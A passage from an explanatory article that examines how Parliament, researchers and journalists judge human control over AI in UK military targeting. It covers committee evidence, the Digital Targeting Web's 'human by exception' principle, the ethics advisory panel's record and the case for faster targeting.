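Some allies may refuse to share those details, because an enemy who obtained them could learn how to fool the sensor. The answers can also go out of date, since Marshall said that forces in Ukraine retrain and repurpose targeting algorithms within days, and often hours. If an ally retrains its model on Tuesday night, Monday's test results are for an older version. Close partners might warn each other about every change, but that is harder across NATO's 32 members, each with several systems. RUSI's *The UK's Digital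 Targeting Web*, published in November 2026, lists trust among the things the web's success depends on.

In The Record, Hockenhull objected that secrecy about threats to Britain means asking the public "to trust us without seeing the evidence". A commander who acts on an ally's data is in a similar position unless someone on the British side has seen how well the ally's system works, and Hockenhull didn't say whose job that should be.

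## How Parliament, researchers and journalists judge human control in UK military AI

Forces News and The Record published interviews that mostly let Hockenhull speak for himself and did not assess his ethics. The Forces News headline included both parts of his message, that Britain must exploit AI and stay "morally sound". The Record's headline was about war reaching Britain, and the targeting web was only part of the conversation.

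Parliamentary committees, researchers, campaigners and reporters have focused more on the policy and programmes Hockenhull helped to lead than on Hockenhull himself. Their judgements apply to a large organisation where other people made many of the decisions.

### His deputy's evidence to the Lords

Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, Hockenhull's deputy at Strategic Command, gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on 7 September 2023 alongside James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, and Paul Lincoln, the 2nd Permanent Secretary. The transcript, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee, 2023), is good evidence of what they were willing to tell Parliament and which questions they couldn't answer, but weaker evidence of what happens in an operations room.

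Copinger-Symes said the military's own AI for recognition tasks was mostly still in research and development. During that year's evacuation from Sudan, British forces had used commercial tools to find safe places and gatherings of civilians. Four months after Copinger-Symes spoke, Forces News reported Hockenhull as saying that AI helped analysts identify targets. Both accounts can be true, because Copinger-Symes ruled out only "full-scale deployment", but they leave it unclear how much AI was used in targeting.

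Copinger-Symes also talked about bias, which Hockenhull did not mention in his published interview. If most of the forces' pictures of an enemy tank show it against dark green European countryside, a model may miss the same tank in a desert. Copinger-Symes wanted to fill the gap with artificial pictures. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, objected that the people who make such pictures have biases too, and Copinger-Symes agreed that "eliminating bias absolutely is impossible". He said the forces could control for known biases, which leaves unknown ones in the system until a test or a strike exposes them.

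The Bishop of Coventry asked about weapons that keep learning after they enter service. Lincoln said that if machine learning led a weapon to do something substantially different, the ministry would have to repeat its legal review. Copinger-Symes said officials were looking at how to make such checks in the field, but were "probably not there yet". None of the witnesses could say how long a review normally takes. Cartlidge later said an urgent review could be very quick, but one for a complex weapon could take far longer.

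The length of a review matters because, as Marshall pointed out, algorithms change quickly in wartime. If a review took three weeks and the enemy changed its camouflage every week, a commander would have to choose between an approved model that no longer works well and a better one that nobody has reviewed. Lincoln's answer would exempt minor updates from review, but somebody would still have to decide which updates are minor.

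Lord Browne also asked whether a "black box" system could pass a legal review. Lincoln replied, without saying yes or no, that people need to understand how a weapon operates and that it must prove reliable.

### What counts as human involvement

Cartlidge's main example of acceptable autonomy was Phalanx, a naval gun that can engage incoming missiles by itself once a commander has switched it on. He told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that the commander's decision to switch it on kept the gun within international law. He said the gun would be fully autonomous if it could "just choose to come on and engage".

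Taken literally, that test rules out very little, since somebody turns on nearly every weapon. Cartlidge also mentioned the anti-tank mine, which can go off long after the soldier who laid it has left. Phalanx is easier to accept mainly because it shoots only at certain kinds of object that threaten the ship. Someone who launches a drone to search a town for military lorries knows much less about what it will attack than someone who turns on Phalanx. Lincoln came closer to this point when he mentioned the scenarios programmed into Phalanx, the warning signs around minefields and the rules of engagement.

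Lincoln also said that humans would "always be accountable" for their actions, and that a fully autonomous weapon would leave no human accountable. That explains why the ministry rejects such weapons, but it doesn't show that the person accountable for a permitted weapon can control it.

In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee asked the government to build human control into every stage of a weapon's life and to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. In February 2024, the government accepted the need for human involvement throughout but refused to adopt a definition. A definition could become outdated as technology changes, and a badly drawn one could cover Phalanx. Without one, however, Parliament has to rely on the ministry's word that a given weapon does not count as autonomous.

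MPs had no more success the following month. In the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2024), Sarah Atherton asked Cartlidge to define "meaningful human control". He answered with "context-appropriate human involvement", which made another member laugh. He then talked about Phalanx again. He promised that Britain would obey international law, but was wary of "overly restraining our development efforts" when adversaries might ignore such norms.

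At that hearing, Copinger-Symes said units were tempted to buy their own cloud services and tools because that was quicker, and admitted that "we do a lot of that". Asked whether defence had the resources and skills to keep up, he said "The easy answer is no", though he thought defence was taking the right steps.

Hockenhull's answers are more useful for judging human control than the argument over definitions. If five units each buy a different target detector, each detector needs people who can test it and explain its limits to commanders. If there are too few of these people, some testing will be late or poor, regardless of the policy on human involvement.

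### "Human by exception"

More recent criticism has focused on the Digital Targeting Web. In May 2026, POST, Parliament's science and technology office, described it as still in development, so documents about it mostly show what officials want to build.

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* quotes slides from an industry day in March 2026, which it attributes to the ministry's Defence Targeting Enterprise. The slides list "automation by default, human by exception" as a strategic principle. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on the programme's slides in November 2026 and gave the wording as "autonomous by default". The difference could be important, because software that automatically forwards coordinates to a gun crew is automation, while software that chooses the crew's targets is much closer to autonomy. Neither version of the slogan alone shows which tasks the officials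 had in mind.

"Human by exception" is more worrying if it applies to choosing targets. Suppose software processes 1,000 detections and refers only the 100 with the lowest confidence scores to a person. If 1% of the other 900 are wrong, nine mistakes go through unreviewed. This can happen because a model can also give a high score to a wrong label, for example when it labels a crane as a missile launcher.

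The Ministry of Defence's published brief to industry, *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), is more cautious. It has human operators validate the AI's outputs and make sure that they comply with the rules of engagement, and it requires AI support to stay within the legal framework for targeting. But its key sentence is badly worded, which is unfortunate in a brief to the companies that will write the software. It requires humans to "remain in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", which literally leaves the decisions to the machine. The ministry almost certainly meant that the AI should do the augmenting, since the same page describes human validation.

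Another principle in the brief, "Assume automation; prove trust", is that processes should run at machine speed, with explanations and audit trails that nobody can alter. After a strike, an audit trail helps investigators find out who approved it, but by then it is too late to save the people the strike killed.

The Ministry of Defence also asks companies how it should test and assure the models in the web, and wants automatic reviews of each update so that it doesn't have to depend on long assurance processes. Copinger-Symes had described a similar problem in 2023, more than two years before this request.

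Neither document replaces JSP 936, which still applies to the web. The RUSI paper cites the slides without naming an individual author, and Hockenhull's successor also took over in March 2026. The fact that the programme developed under Hockenhull's command isn't enough to attribute the slogan to him.

### Can legal checks make targeting faster?

Another principle on the slides is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* calls this a fundamental misunderstanding, because safeguards add steps that take time. It compares them to friction, which can't speed up a moving object. UK Defence Journal opened its report on the paper with that criticism.

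The comparison goes a little too far, because a check sometimes has to delay or stop an attack. If officials insist that safeguards must never slow operations, an officer who needs another ten minutes to identify a building properly would break that principle. Safeguards can still speed up decisions. If lawyers agree a list of protected hospitals before a battle, an officer can check a target against it in seconds instead of phoning for advice. In December 2025, members of the ministry's own ethics panel similarly argued that ethics could set clear boundaries and so allow confident decisions and faster progress.

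The slides also contain a goal in the form "XX targets in XX time", with the numbers left blank. An analyst who correctly rejects a doubtful target adds nothing to a target count. The RUSI paper mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, which is one every 29 seconds. If each target needed a ten-minute check by one person, the checks would take 500 hours a day and require about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could find that many people, but the same paper says one attraction of these systems is that they need fewer targeting staff.

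The paper predicts that commanders in a large war will pass authority for most strikes down to mid-level and even junior officers. Ministers would then answer politically for attacks they didn't control. Delegating this authority can still count as human control, since a captain who can see the target may understand it better than a minister in London. But the captain needs training, time and clear limits.

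The RUSI paper's evidence on attitudes is uncomfortable for the ministry. Some practitioners doubted that targeting needs such rigorous safeguards when the enemy ignores the rules, and ministry policy officials said they wanted more speed and capacity "while maintaining quality". The paper draws on interviews, which can show that these attitudes exist but not how common they are or whether anyone has skipped a check. According to the paper, there is little detailed public data on checks in recent operations. The defence and technology companies Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales supported the paper, though RUSI says it keeps its independence.

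### The ethics panel's record

The Ministry of Defence was slow to produce detailed ethical guidance. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI MoD's timid approach to challenging ethical issues* (2023), by a group that campaigns against armed drones, used documents obtained under freedom of information law to show that the guidance was still in draft. The ministry eventually published the rules as JSP 936 in November 2024, 29 months after the five principles, so the complaint about delay was fair.

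The AI Ethics Advisory Panel could only advise. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford ethicist and panel member, told the Lords committee that the panel was a good effort but that "more should be done", according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee*.

The Ministry of Defence says on the panel's web page that the panel meets "several times a year", but going by its minutes, it seems to meet about twice. The seventh meeting was in January 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024), and the eleventh was in December 2025. Between February and December 2025, the ministry announced the Digital Targeting Web and turned Strategic Command into CSOC, but the panel didn't meet. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in November 2026 that the panel hadn't met since the December meeting.

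The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that in December members asked to meet more often and officials agreed to plan a regular schedule. The ministry hadn't yet confirmed who would chair the panel. Copinger-Symes had attended in May 2024, but the December 2025 attendance list identifies nobody from CSOC, the command that led on targeting. The outside experts therefore had few chances to question the people responsible for targeting, though one absence doesn't prove a lack of interest, and officials elsewhere can review a project without the panel.

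When the panel met, Alex Blanchard, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told members that false information from a decision aid causes harm only if a person accepts and acts on it. He therefore wanted to know whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the machine, which is a practical test of human control. Software can allow disagreement but still discourage it, for example by making an officer write a page of explanation for each target they reject.

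Members also warned that tools used well before a strike can have an "invisible" influence on it. A program that determines where to send a surveillance drone affects which targets people find, even though it doesn't choose a target itself. A rule about who approves the final shot would not cover such a program. Members feared that, over time, human oversight could become secondary to the demands of the technology.

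### The case for moving faster

Human judgement isn't always better than a machine's. Lincoln told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that soldiers who are cold, wet, tired and hungry make mistakes, and argued that better analysis would help them. The ethics panel also wanted the ministry to consider the ethical risks of not using AI. A commander who refuses to use a tested detector is also making a moral choice if it would have shown that a supposed military convoy was a line of ambulances.

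Slow targeting also carries a military risk, because in a war with hundreds of strikes a day it gives enemy launchers time to move and fire again. RUSI's November 2026 paper on the programme, *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, finds "strong foundations" as well as gaps. It recommends balancing assurance with operational pace and testing the web at a realistic scale, which would give commanders better evidence than slogans or interviews.

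By May 2026 some officials wanted to make human involvement optional, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". According to the Greek newspaper To Vima's account of the interview, his reason is that he expects adversaries not to follow the same rules.

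The size of this change depends on what Carns meant. If "in the loop" means approving each shot, existing policy already lets commanders do without that approval, as it does with Phalanx. If the officials want weapons to select and attack people without even preset limits, they would have to abandon the 2022 policy. The enemy's conduct is a reason to want faster defences, but it doesn't make a bus a lawful target when a weapon misidentifies it.

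*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026, or about 75 an hour. Strikes on a school in Minab reportedly killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children, and accounts of the attack have blamed human error. The attack shows that human involvement doesn't always prevent terrible mistakes, though it doesn't prove that AI caused the deaths, and the campaign wasn't a British operation.

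Iain Overton, of the research charity Action on Armed Violence, is more sceptical of Britain's plans. In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), he criticises secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. In *Autonomous military targeting*, he adds that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. That failure also matters to anyone who favours faster adoption, because the strongest moral argument for AI in targeting is that it could kill fewer civilians by mistake, and the ministry can't show that it does without counting the civilians its strikes kill.
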